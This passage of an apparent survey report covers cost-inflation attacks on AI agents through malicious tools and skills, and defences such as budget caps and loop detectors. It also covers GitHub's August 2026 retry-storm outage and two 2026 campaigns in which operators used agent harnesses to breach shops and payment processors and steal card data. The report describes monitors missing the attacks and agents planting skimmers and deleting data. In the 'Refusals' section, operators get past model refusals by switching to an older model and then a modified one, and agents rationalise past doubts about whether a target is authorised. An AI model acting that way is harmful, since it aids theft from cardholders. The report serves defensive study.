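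The agents in OpenClaw also had more ways to respond. When the malicious skill called for long text, they often wrote a short script to produce it. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, and most of its extra cost came from rereading the growing context. Agents in the simulator could not write such scripts, so its results may be a poor guide to what a capable agent would do in practice.

Money is a better basis for comparison. The most expensive attack by Zhang and colleagues cost about 136 times as much as their most expensive harmless session, and the largest increase in Dong and Lu's study was about 15-fold. No session in either study cost more than $4. The damage becomes serious when a popular tool attacks many users or one user's agent calls it all day. At $0.82 each, a thousand sessions a day would cost $820.

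### How a correct answer hides the attack

In the simulator, agents under attack wrote far too much but still gave the right answer in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the test collection. Without the attack, they succeeded in 84% to 100%. Users often judge an agent by its answers, and those who check nothing else might notice a slight decline or no change.

Automated monitors did little better. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to check their own work for suspicious behaviour and gave full records of the sessions to two safety models. Each method flagged less than 3% of the attacks. These monitors mostly look for harmful or irrelevant content, and the extra calls seemed like a tedious but necessary part of the task.

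Dong and Lu point out that a chat window may show the user every repeated call, a terminal may reduce them to a few progress messages, and a scheduled task may show nothing until the bill arrives. A delay can also be a clue, since one successful attack on Gemini added 56 seconds. The attack doesn't always preserve the answer. In the heaviest test with Claude, the victim would have paid about a dollar and received no usable result.

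### Caps, alerts and step limits

A spending alert works only if somebody reads it and stops the agent in time, which is unlikely overnight. A hard cap works automatically, but it can still act too late because many budget tools add up the cost only after each call. One call can then push spending over the cap before the tool blocks the next.

Khan compared several approaches using a cap of about half a cent. Limits on the number of steps performed worst, allowing spending of up to 1,395% of the cap, because they don't account for the price of each step. Tools that checked the cost after each call let one excessive call through. Khan's own software library checks before each call and never exceeded the cap. Like a provider with cost-weighted limits, it deducts a high estimate first and then refunds the difference. It refuses any call that the remaining budget can't cover.

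By default, the library reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call, so it may refuse calls that the budget could have covered. It also can't guarantee the cap for reasoning models, because providers bill for the hidden text these models generate, which may exceed the requested output limit. For those models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

The library's main innovation is for agents that share a budget. Suppose an agent with $1 left starts two helpers. If both check the balance before either spends anything, each sees $1 and together they can spend $2. Khan's library, written in the programming language Rust, requires the first agent to divide the budget, and a program that tries to give the whole amount to both helpers won't compile. In a test of this error, unprotected code overspent in all 30 runs, while code using the library never did. But a conventional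 counter that let only one helper use the balance at a time did just as well, and for a single agent four lines of Python were enough. The library mainly prevents programmers from forgetting such a precaution, but none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust.

### Budgets for individual tasks

A separate budget for each task keeps one runaway agent from spending all the money in the account, but someone has to decide how much a task should cost. If the budget is generous, an attacker can spend most of it. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and tool calls reduced their attack's cost to the victim without preventing the attack, because the malicious tool used as much of the allowance as it could.

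A tight budget stops legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive tool steps, which interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to twelve steps. In another experiment, an agent with a fixed cap of $0.10 completed only 13 of 24 tasks. They then let the budget rise from $0.10 to $0.13 and $0.16 when software outside the model confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent completed 22 tasks, and the average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113.

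That result is promising, but the experiment had no group with a fixed cap of $0.16, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra money rather than from checking progress. The method also needs milestones that software can verify, which are easier to define for a database query than for open-ended research.

Budget caps give attackers another way to cause harm. If a malicious tool uses up the budget before the agent has finished, the victim loses less money than without a cap but doesn't get the work done.

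### Detecting loops and shortening the context

The simplest loop detectors look for repeated calls, so they can catch an agent that keeps sending the same failed request. A malicious tool can evade them by varying its text or sending the agent to a second tool. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how quickly the input grew from one call to the next. Their rule raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless tests and was usually the first safeguard to react to an attack. A plain limit of 20,000 input tokens raised no false alarms and also stopped every type of attack, but it acted later. About 26% of the attack got through first, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted version of the growth rule.

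The researchers combined the growth rule with limits on context size, tool calls and total cost. These four safeguards stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences designed to avoid particular limits. Together, the four safeguards stopped each one before it cost more than about 11 cents.

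A harness can also shorten old tool results so that they cost less to send again. Deleting them is risky when a task depends on earlier results. On such tasks, agents with two providers each completed only 2 of 12 after deletion, compared with 10 and 11 when the harness kept short summaries. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them, so the saving is useful but much smaller than the attack multipliers might suggest.

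### Enforcement outside the agent's code

A budget inside the agent's own program fails if the program has a bug or the agent can run commands that bypass it. In ROME's case, the alert came from a firewall on the training servers that the agent didn't control. Providers can likewise enforce spending limits on their own servers, where a customer's code can't bypass them. Khan describes a control on Amazon Bedrock that cuts off access when a session reaches its budget, but it can't divide the budget between agents within the session or cover spending with other providers.

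An operator that uses several providers can send all model calls through a proxy, a separate program that keeps a single total across them. The proxy also needs to count paid tools, or it will miss charges like the $330 document requests in Fuze's story.

Few public tools appear to include such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects them, and found visible signs of at least one of their four safeguards in only 71. This count probably understates how many agents have protection, since the researchers argue that limits belong in the harness rather than in the tools.

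They also propose a hierarchy of limits. The AI provider would set a limit for the account, the company using the agent would divide that among applications, and users could set lower limits for their own tasks. Nobody could raise a limit set at a higher level, so a user who wanted to let a long task continue might have to ask the company for more money.

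## How overload spreads between services

A spending cap protects whoever pays the bill but does little for other users of the same service. An overloaded service can stay down long after engineers have fixed the original fault, and it can take other services down with it. Both happen largely because programs repeat failed requests.

### How a retry storm keeps going

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It answers them in the order they arrive. If a client gets no answer within ten seconds, it sends the request again, making up to four attempts.

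A fault now halves the capacity to 500 requests a second. Unanswered requests pile up at 300 a second, and after about 17 seconds the queue holds 5,000, which would take the server ten seconds to process. From then on, clients give up before their answers arrive. The server typically can't detect this, so it keeps processing requests that nobody is waiting for.

Each new request soon leads to four attempts, so the server receives 3,200 requests a second. When engineers repair the fault, capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second, less than a third of the load, so the service still cannot handle the customers it served easily an hour earlier.

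To end the retry storm, engineers have to turn some clients away. If they admit only 200 new requests a second, the service receives at most 800 attempts a second, even if clients try each request four times. The queue shrinks, answers start arriving in time and the retries stop. The engineers can then gradually let the other clients back in.

Most of the damage in this example comes from wasted work. If the server could reject excess requests with almost no processing, it would use its full capacity for clients that were still waiting, and it would recover without intervention.

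Agents can repeat requests at two levels. The harness may retry a failed tool call automatically, and the model may then read the error message and make the same call again. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of agents that went over budget.

### How retries multiply across layers

Large services consist of many smaller ones that call each other. Suppose a website calls a gateway, the gateway calls a login service and the login service calls a database. If the database is down and each caller makes up to four attempts, the login service sends four queries for every request it receives. The gateway asks it four times, which makes 16 queries, and the website asks the gateway four times, which makes 64. In general, if k layers each make up to m attempts and all of them fail, one request becomes:

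m × m × … × m = m^k

An agent that calls the website's API four times adds another layer and raises the total to 256.

The multiplier is much smaller when some attempts succeed. If each query fails independently with probability p, the average number of queries per request in the three-layer example is (1 − p^64)/(1 − p). This is 2 when half the queries fail, 10 when 90% fail and 47 when 99% fail. Retries therefore add little load during a minor fault but a great deal during a near-total failure. Failures during an overload also tend to cluster, which raises the average.

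Despite this, programmers have good reason to use retries, which usually make a service more available (Hochstein, 2026, *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*). But retries also add complexity, which can create new ways to fail.

### GitHub's growth before the outage

GitHub is one of the largest services that agents and human programmers share. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* reports that GitHub has 225 million users. In October 2025 GitHub began work to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed a thirtyfold increase. Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote in April that agentic workflows had "accelerated sharply" and that API use was also growing quickly.

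GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project, rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August. At that pace, a site with twice the capacity it needed would run out in about four months. GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and moved much of its load to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which carried 58% of the load by August, up from 12% in May.

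The number of commits understates the work involved, because when a programmer or agent pushes (uploads) new commits, automated systems test the code and scan it for security flaws. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that each push can lead to thousands of additional reads.

Agents' share of the growth is less certain. The best evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. Agents that GitHub could detect wrote the first draft of more than 40% of them in September, up from 17% in March, according to Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026). ITPro quotes an executive at APIContext, which sells API monitoring, who said commits were on track to rise 1,400% from 2025 to 2026, mostly because of AI tools. That looks far too high for the whole year, because GitHub's own annual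 total rose 166% in the 12 months to September, from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion.

GitHub's monthly figures are also hard to reconcile. It reported 7.38 billion commits for September, two and a half times the figure it had given in August. Even if every month from October to April had matched April's 1.4 billion, and every month from May to August had reached 2.9 billion, the year including September would come to less than 29 billion, well short of the yearly total of 34.3 billion. GitHub probably counted commits differently in the two sets of figures, so they don't show that activity more than doubled in a month.

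### The outage of 17 August 2026

The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. At its peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, along with about half of the downloads of project archives and raw files. GitHub (2026) published a root-cause report the same day, and the sequence of failures in it resembles the three-layer example.

Traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States. A sidecar, a helper program that handles network traffic for the service it runs beside, reached the limit on how many requests it could process at once. Hochstein finds GitHub's wording unclear on whether this happened to one sidecar or many. Autoscaling should have started more copies, but a misconfigured policy monitored only the main service. Requests backed up until four load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, ran out of capacity for network connections. Those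 machines also carried the traffic for checking users' identities, so logins slowed or failed across many GitHub products. GitHub's own software then retried the failed requests and overloaded its internal load balancers.

Engineers moved some of the traffic to Northern Virginia. When they paused the load-balancing software on all four saturated machines at once, most services recovered quickly, and the most severe disruption had ended by 16:36 UTC.

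Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took much longer to recover. An editor needs a temporary pass from the Copilot Token Service before it can use Copilot. Slow replies from one internal endpoint triggered a previously unknown bug in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, which made it send many extra requests after a failure. Traffic to the token service rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. The token service didn't fully recover until 21:02, almost four and a half hours after most of GitHub. Copilot continued to work in GitHub's command-line tool and its own app, which is consistent with a fault in the editor.

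As Hochstein notes, GitHub couldn't fix the editor on its users' computers during an outage. Its engineers reduced the gateway's retries and blocked requests for passes by returning error code 403, "forbidden". They let the traffic back in one site at a time so that requests could succeed.

### What caused it

Several things went wrong that day, and the evidence connecting them to AI agents varies.

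| Factor | Part in the outage | Known connection to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in traffic | Took the data centre to a new peak | Agents contributed to the year's growth, but GitHub hasn't published their share of that day's traffic |
| Autoscaling policy | Stopped the sidecar from scaling | None reported |
| Retries | Overloaded the load balancers and the token service | The token-service surge came from a bug in an editor, with no sign that a model chose to retry |
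| Scraping of download servers | Hampered recovery | GitHub hasn't said who was responsible |

The outage was an overload, and nothing GitHub has published suggests that any agent was trying to seize capacity. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* links the growth in commits to AI-written code, but GitHub's August post does not. Xataka notes that GitHub never directly blamed agents for the outage.

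GitHub's Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change had caused the outage, while the company's root-cause report cites a misconfigured policy. Both can be right if the policy had been in place for some time and did no harm until traffic grew.

Fedorov described the outage as a capacity failure. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google handles overload, disagreed in a comment reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026). He argued that no system has infinite capacity, so the real fault was that GitHub collapsed when demand exceeded its limits instead of getting worse gradually. The token service is an example that supports his view, because its normal traffic was no more than 9,000 requests a second and GitHub could hardly have kept ten times that capacity idle in case of a bug.

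An earlier outage that month, which lasted almost 11 hours, also fits his argument. On 6 August a routine software update briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved to the other sites overloaded them. GitHub (2026) explains in its August availability report that the machines that run automated jobs then received jobs that were no longer valid. They kept retrying these instead of taking on real work, so the backlog kept growing.

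### Dependence on a few suppliers

Overload also spreads when many agents rely on the same supplier. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public survey of agent products, found that many depend on the same few models and platforms.

GitHub's records contain small examples of what happens when a supplier fails. On 27 August, the supplier of the Kimi K3 model had trouble, and at the worst point more than half of Copilot's requests to that model failed. Requests to other models were unaffected. On 28 October, problems with outside suppliers degraded six Copilot models at once, according to status messages in Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026). Five had GPT names and the other belonged to Microsoft's MAI family. A customer whose main and backup models were both among those six would have found both degraded.

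In these incidents, a supplier's failure reached its customers. Whether the failure would then overload other suppliers has to be inferred. Suppose three AI companies each run at 70% of capacity and one goes down. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each has to handle 105% of its capacity, and retries add more. This assumes customers can switch immediately, but many can't because they have no account with another company or have built their agent around one model.

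### Agents that act alike

Agents could also overload a service by sending requests at the same moment. Suppose each of 1,000 agents makes one heavy request to a server every 100 seconds, at times unrelated to the others. The server receives about ten requests a second and almost never more than 25. If all the agents react to the same event, such as a price change or an error message, the server may get 1,000 requests in one second. A server built for 25 requests a second would then fail, even though the average load is the same.

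Agents built on the same model may read the same message and reach the same decision, as in the "agent bank run" that Stein cites. This is still a prediction, and no public account of GitHub's August outages describes agents making the same choice at once.

The closest observed case is the Visual Studio Code bug, where many copies of the editor responded to the same delay in the same harmful way. Those copies followed fixed code, whereas a model's answers vary even to the same prompt, and agents with different instructions and histories may respond less uniformly than the editor did. But many agents share a harness as well as a model, and a harness with a fixed retry rule behaves much like the editor. The risk probably also depends on the model, since Haiku and Luna behaved differently in the earlier experiment with two services.

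### Limiting retries

A retry budget caps retries as a share of ordinary requests. With a budget of 10%, a service that normally receives 800 requests a second gets at most 880, even if every request fails. That would be below the repaired capacity of 1,000 in the first example, so the storm would end by itself. Across three layers, the worst case falls from 64 requests to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33. However, some requests fail that would have succeeded with one more attempt.

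Backoff makes clients wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. The waits also need to be random. If 10,000 clients fail together and all wait four seconds, they return together, whereas random waits spread over ten seconds bring back about 1,000 a second. Random backoff breaks up the surges, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts each client is allowed. If new requests keep arriving during a long outage, the delayed retries eventually add up to the same load as immediate ones. Backoff works better with an agent that can't take its next step until it has an answer, because the wait delays the rest of its work.

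After the August outages, GitHub promised consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between its own services. It also said it would fix the editor bug and make autoscaling account for sidecars. These retry budgets don't control what an outside agent sends, so agent operators need retry limits too.

When too many requests fail, a circuit breaker stops the calling program from sending any more for a while. The program then tries a few and resumes only if they succeed. This pause gives the overloaded service time to clear its queue. A breaker that is too sensitive can turn a partial fault into a complete one, because it also blocks requests that would have worked.

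A burst of events overloaded a shared database at GitHub on 26 August. Actions, GitHub's automation service, had no automatic breaker for incoming work, so engineers had to throttle the work by hand. At first they still let through slightly too much for the database to recover. GitHub has since promised an automatic breaker.

### Containing an overload

Even with fewer retries, a service may receive more requests than it can handle. It can then shed load by rejecting the least important requests before doing much work on them. Forero Cuervo adds that clients shouldn't retry rejected requests and should slow down after a rejection. In June, GitHub (2026) was testing load shedding for database queries on 5% of its live traffic. By August, its overload protection for Git, the system that stores the code, was serving 6.4% more traffic and had cut the longest delays by 78%.

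Agents make it harder for an overloaded service to choose which requests to reject. An overnight job can usually be delayed, but the service may not be able to tell it from a request by an agent whose user is waiting for the result. If operators label their own requests, they have an incentive to mark everything urgent.

Isolation contains an overload by giving services or customers separate resources. On 17 August, the failure spread from one part of GitHub to many others through a shared login path. GitHub has since reported moving its core authentication tables off its oldest shared database, which removed about a million queries a second from that database's replicas. Separate systems cost more because one can't use another's spare capacity.

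A second supplier helps if the first fails, provided the two don't share a weak point. During the Kimi K3 trouble, Copilot's "Auto" setting sent requests to a different model, and users who had chosen Auto noticed nothing. But a backup can fail to take over. When a cloud database that Copilot relied on had a regional outage on 20 August, GitHub's first attempts to switch regions failed because of a storage setting.

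Switching can also move the overload. GitHub said Northern Virginia successfully served the traffic it received on 17 August, but also described a retry storm there. Users might cause a similar shift between companies. Kyler Middleton, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot desktop released amid reliability and pricing concerns* (2026), expects people to leave GitHub for another platform if its rate limits become too strict. That platform would then have to handle their agents' traffic.

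Hochstein would like companies to focus less on preventing a repeat of the last outage and more on tools for handling one they haven't foreseen, such as controls that block one type of request and readmit it slowly. GitHub's engineers had such a control for the token service. But to reduce the gateway's retries, they had to change its code through a pull request, and pull requests were among the features failing that day.

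## Agents that steal card data from shops and payment processors

The card thefts of autumn 2026 were deliberate, unlike the overloads at Wikidata and GitHub, which nobody is known to have intended. In each of two campaigns, one against online shops and the other against payment processors, an operator used agents to break into companies and copy card numbers. Most of what is known about both campaigns comes from servers that the operators failed to protect.

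### The campaign against online shops

On 22 September 2026, the cybersecurity company Gambit Security published *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (Sela, 2026), which describes an operator who had been attacking retailers since July with three open-source harnesses. Strix, a penetration-testing tool, searched the shops' websites for flaws. Penetration testing normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Cairn took a target and an objective, such as administrator access, and worked for hours to break in. Hermes, an agent with a long-term memory, coordinated the campaign and did some of the hacking.

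The operator reached the models through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models from one account. Strix ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cairn used the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Hermes used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The targets came from a public ranking of websites by traffic. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), the attackers kept the shopping category and removed shops on the big standard platforms, which left shops with more custom code. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* reports that one of the AI tools drew up the list, so it isn't clear how much of the selection the human did.

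The operator's role after that is better documented. The operator typed 1,951 prompts over 260 Hermes sessions, about 7.5 per session. Most were short instructions in Chinese to start an attack or take a general next step, and Sela puts the number at only a few per target. Some were checks on the work, such as whether a planted script would attract attention. The operator supervised the agents and left most of the technical decisions to them.

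This let one person attack many shops at the same time. In the last nine days of August, Strix ran 146 times against 138 hosts and logged 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours of real time, an average of more than three scans at once. When the agents got into a company, it usually took them less than a day.

Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". The companies they reached during the campaign include a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline and a large distributor of industrial supplies. Two companies lost more than 600,000 unexpired card records between them. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* reports that 488,372 of the cards, or 79.0%, were American, which implies a total of about 618,000.

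The weaknesses were familiar, including flaws in the shops' own web code, poorly protected passwords and accounts with more access than they needed. In one case the agents combined several of these until they could decrypt stored card numbers.

The agents also destroyed data. At a bicycle retailer, a cleanup routine meant to delete an agent's working tables matched table names too broadly and deleted 180 tables, including backups made by the shop's administrators. That looks like a mistake, but elsewhere the destruction was planned. @IT describes a Hermes skill file with a procedure for erasing a shop's original card data once the agent had copied it.

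### How Gambit knows, and where the counts conflict

Gambit recovered the staging server, the machine from which the operator ran the attacks. Gambit's best evidence is the stolen data and tools on that server, and the skimmers that its researchers saw on live websites or found in web scanners' records. The rest of its evidence comes from logs, including the agents' own reports of what they had achieved.

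Some of those reports may be false, since an agent can claim a success it hasn't had. Sela accepted some that Gambit couldn't verify because the ones it could verify were accurate and the logs often recorded a successful response from the victim's server. He allows for a few errors and expects the real damage to be larger than reported. Somebody had also deleted 57 of the 105 September projects, so Gambit could examine only 48. Because more than half the records are missing, the true success rate could be higher than 27 in 105, or about a quarter.

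The number of skimmers is the most confusing figure. Sela's opening summary mentions skimmers on the websites of five companies, while Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) gives at least 119 websites. Origo's figure is probably the sum of two counts in Constantin's *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (2026), which reports that Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 named victims and found them on more than 100 other sites. The five companies may be the subset of those 19 that were hit in the September attacks, but this is a guess.

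The operator asked for skimmers at 27 or more named victims, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies. These may not be the same companies, because the operator may have ordered skimmers for companies the agents never compromised, and some compromised companies may have had no checkout page worth infecting.

None of these figures includes the number of cards the skimmers copied. The 600,000 records came from two companies, and customers at more than a hundred infected sites may have lost card details that nobody has counted. At one US wine retailer, according to Constantin, a scheduled job reinstalled the skimmer every two minutes, so the checkout could still be infected after the shop updated its website.

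Reports also differ on the operator's origin. TechRadar says Gambit believes the attackers are Chinese, whereas Constantin says Gambit doesn't tie the campaign to any named group or country. The prompts are good evidence that the operator reads and writes Chinese, but they don't establish the operator's nationality or location.

### The campaign against payment processors

SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, reported the processor campaign on 30 November. It had found a server open to anyone on the internet that held the operator's whole working directory, including stolen databases, attack tools and logs of the agents' activity. The campaign ran from 17 to 25 November.

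The human again chose the targets. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator screened 188 shop domains in high-risk lines of business to find the processors that receive full card details. Strix then carried out 28 assessments of 26 payment and affiliate providers (affiliate providers pay websites for sending customers to shops). It ran on DeepSeek models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors*, counts more than 40,000 tool calls, which is over 1,400 per assessment, and 105 flaws found, of which 16 were high-severity or critical. (That 105 has nothing to do with Gambit's 105 attack projects.)

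The flaws were again ordinary. TuttoTech's *Rubati i dati di oltre 700.000 carte di pagamento con l’AI* (2026) lists weak passwords, credentials published in code and databases that outsiders could reach. The operator's cruder methods were less successful. ThreatRoundup reports that the operator generated about 129.6 million username and password pairs for payment and betting sites, but that the surviving logs contain no successful login from any of them.

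Three processors lost card data. A Spanish platform that routes payments lost about 3.47 million records, from which SOCRadar extracted more than 544,000 distinct card numbers. The card data had been encrypted, but the attackers recovered the key. A British gateway lost more than 527,000 sales records with about 190,700 distinct cards, many of them with CVVs. An aggregator for the Russian market lost 3,684 card numbers, without names, CVVs or expiry dates. Five other organisations had some data exposed, including an online pharmacy and a cryptocurrency payment processor.

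SOCRadar counted 737,793 stolen cards after removing duplicates, test cards and malformed numbers. The four million stolen records mentioned in some coverage also include transactions and user accounts, and one card can appear in many transactions.

The evidence that agents stole the card data is weaker than the headlines suggest. The logs contain a detailed record of Strix's search for flaws, but SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents broke in and copied card data. TecnoAndroid's *Carte di pagamento rubate con agenti IA* describes the evidence for this as no more than clues. A person could have done some of the break-ins and copying using the flaws Strix found.

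SOCRadar also doesn't know who the operator was or whether anyone has used the cards. The files followed a layout common on illegal card markets, which suggests that the operator meant to sell the cards, but the researchers found no listing or sale. Both campaigns used Strix, Cairn and OpenRouter, but this is poor evidence that the same operator ran both, because anyone can download the tools and open an account.

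### What "unexpired" means

Of the 737,793 cards, 400,250 were unexpired, meaning the stolen file listed an expiry date of November 2026 or later. TuttoTech points out that SOCRadar made no transactions and did not check the cards with the card networks. Banks may already have cancelled or replaced any of these cards.

SOCRadar's other test checked structural features of the card numbers, such as the checksum in the final digit, according to iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers*. About one random number in ten passes that checksum, so the test removes garbled data but doesn't indicate whether an account is open. TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen* describes the 400,250 cards as "still valid", which the evidence doesn't establish. Gambit's 600,000 cards were also unexpired, but that doesn't mean they were active.

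For many online purchases a thief also needs the CVV. SOCRadar found one with 184,965 cards. Tom's Guide's *Hackers spent just $200 using AI* counts all of these as unexpired, but TecnoAndroid reports that only 92,356 were, or one in eight of the cards stolen. The number with neither a future expiry date nor a CVV follows from the other figures:

737,793 − (400,250 + 184,965 − 92,356) = 244,934

A third of the stolen cards therefore lacked both features that make such a card most useful. Most of the cards came from the Spanish platform, but many of the CVVs came from the British gateway, so the largest breach wasn't necessarily the most harmful.

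The breakdown by country is approximate. According to TecnoAndroid, SOCRadar identified each card's issuer by matching the card's opening digits against public lists, which can be out of date. SOCRadar attributed 92,774 of the cards to Australian banks and 18,313 to Italian issuers.

### The two campaigns side by side

| | Online shops (Gambit) | Payment processors (SOCRadar) |
|---|---|---|
| Known activity | July to at least 22 September 2026 | 17 to 25 November 2026 |
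| What the human did | Gave short instructions, steered the agents after a break-in and probably helped choose targets | Chose the targets and started the assessments |
| What the agents did | Found flaws, broke in, copied data and planted skimmers | Found and verified flaws; probably also broke in and copied data |
| Models | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek models, including a modified one |
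| AI cost | $12,000 to $18,000 (estimate) | $230.03 paid to OpenRouter; total unknown |
| Companies affected | At least 27 in six days, and tens more since July | Eight, of which three lost card data |
| Cards | More than 600,000, all unexpired | 737,793, of which 400,250 were unexpired |
| Cards with a CVV | Not reported | 184,965, of which 92,356 were unexpired |
| Main evidence | Stolen data, live skimmers and logs | Stolen data and logs |
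| Not confirmed | Some break-ins known only from logs; cards taken by skimmers | Cairn's role; who the operator was |

### AI cost per card

Gambit's cost estimate of $12,000 to $18,000 starts from the operator's OpenRouter account, which showed $7,005.71 spent over the four weeks to 25 August. The operator then continued for three more weeks at about twice the daily number of model calls. At the same cost per call, the total would have been about $17,500, close to the top of Gambit's range. The lower end may allow for a shift to cheaper models.

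Dividing that range by 618,000 cards gives an AI cost of 1.9 to 2.9 cents per card. This includes the cost of every failed attack, although the cards came from two successful ones. It excludes the cost of the operator's time and servers, and the card count excludes cards that the skimmers copied.

The processor campaign looks far cheaper, at 0.03 cents per card or 0.06 cents per unexpired card. But those figures count only the $230.03 that the operator paid OpenRouter. They leave out servers, the operator's time and a second AI service that the operator used for the last four Strix runs. Most importantly, they may leave out Cairn, which probably did the more laborious part of the work. Logged model use for 24 of the 28 Strix runs comes to $75.77. The remaining $154.26 could have paid for Cairn, for unrelated work or for credit that the operator never used.

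The missing costs would have to be large to close the gap. The operator would have had to spend about $8,000 on AI, 35 times the recorded amount, to reach even two cents per unexpired card. The shop campaign allows a rough estimate of the actual spending. Its 101 scans with a recorded cost came to about $2,570, at least a seventh of Gambit's estimate for the whole campaign. If scanning was also a seventh of the AI cost in the processor campaign, the total was around $620, or 0.15 cents per unexpired card. This assumes the two campaigns divided their work similarly, which nobody has established.

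According to the same records, the 101 scans in the shop campaign cost $25.46 on average, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31, while the 24 Strix runs in the processor campaign averaged $3.16. This is why some reports give the cost per target as $25 and others as $3. iTnews gives both figures for the processor campaign, but it probably took the $25 from Gambit's report by mistake. It is less certain why Strix became so much cheaper. Different models may be one reason and caching another. The 28 runs consumed 7.44 billion tokens, which at about $3 a run works out to just over a cent per million tokens. That price makes most sense if the harness kept resending the same long context at a discount.

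As @IT points out, $25.46 is the average cost of a scan and excludes the work that follows. Neither figure is the cost of a successful break-in. Another campaign that used Cairn provides a closer figure. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge described the campaign in October. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the operator spent roughly $5,000 on tokens in less than a month, tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100. That is about $4 per site tried and $50 per breach, though Fagerland estimated the spending and had no bill to confirm it.

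### Why a processor yields more than a shop

A payment processor may have the card details of every customer at every shop it serves, so an attacker who wants cards from a thousand small shops can break into their processor instead of each shop. Most of the shops would also yield very little, because many leave card details to the processor and never store them.

The recorded thefts don't fit this explanation neatly. The two retailers in Gambit's report lost an average of about 309,000 unexpired cards each, while the three processors lost about 133,000 each, so a large retailer can hold more usable cards than a small processor. But the operator of the shop campaign compromised at least 27 companies to find those two retailers. That is about 23,000 unexpired cards per compromised company, compared with 50,000 for each of the eight organisations in the processor campaign. The real gap is probably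 wider, because the operator of the shop campaign had compromised tens of other companies since July.

Attacking processors also reduces the number of targets, and the operator needed to examine only 26 providers, few enough for one person to choose by hand. In a summary quoted by Tom's Guide, SOCRadar said that "targeting processors multiplied the impact of these basic failures". A weak password at a processor exposed the customers of many shops in several countries, while one at a single shop would have exposed only that shop's orders.

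A processor breach is harder for cardholders to trace. iTnews reported that about 97% of the stolen Australian card numbers matched billing data from the British gateway. The Australian banks and the shops were not necessarily at fault, and many cardholders will never have heard of the gateway. SOCRadar notified the companies but hasn't named them publicly, so customers can't look up whether they are affected, and their banks have to work it out from the card numbers.

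These processors may not be typical of the industry. They served businesses in fields such as online betting, grey-market medicines, food supplements and cryptocurrency. The British gateway's records contained CVVs, although the card industry forbids storing them after a payment is approved. The thefts are strong evidence that an attacker with cheap agents can find the weakest processors. It is still unknown whether the same agents could get into a large, well-defended one.

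### Refusals

Many AI models are trained to refuse requests to break into other people's systems. In the shop campaign, Sela reports, newer models refused the requests that came through Hermes, and the operator then settled on Claude Opus 4.6. The refusals didn't stop the campaign because this older, less cautious model was still on sale. According to etailment, Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare have since taken countermeasures.

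In the processor campaign, no recorded run ended in a refusal. The agents treated their task as an authorised security test. One questioned whether a target was in scope, then talked itself out of the objection. Another, according to iTnews, remarked that a target looked like criminal infrastructure and carried on.

Models cannot easily tell a thief from a professional security tester, because both make nearly the same requests. Security companies use tools like Strix every day with their clients' permission, but the model usually has only the operator's word that permission was given. A model that refused every such request would be useless to the people who repair these flaws.

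For its last four runs, the operator switched to a DeepSeek variant supposedly modified to refuse less often. It is unclear why, since none of the earlier recorded runs had ended in a refusal. The switch shows that refusals are a limited defence, because people who can download a model can also retrain it. Refusals may still slow down operators who depend on the strongest commercial models, and the suppliers of those models can also watch for suspicious accounts.

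### How much of the theft is due to AI?

Criminals stole cards on this scale before they had agents, and some still do it without them. In September 2026 the research group Cybernews described an attack on 782 point-of-sale systems, which shops use to take card payments in person. Most of the machines were in Brazil. TechRadar's *Hackers steal over 1 million credit card details across 20 countries* reports that the attacker stole more than a million cards with conventional malware, which exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed almost two years earlier. That is more cards than either agent campaign took, and an average of about 1,300 per machine.

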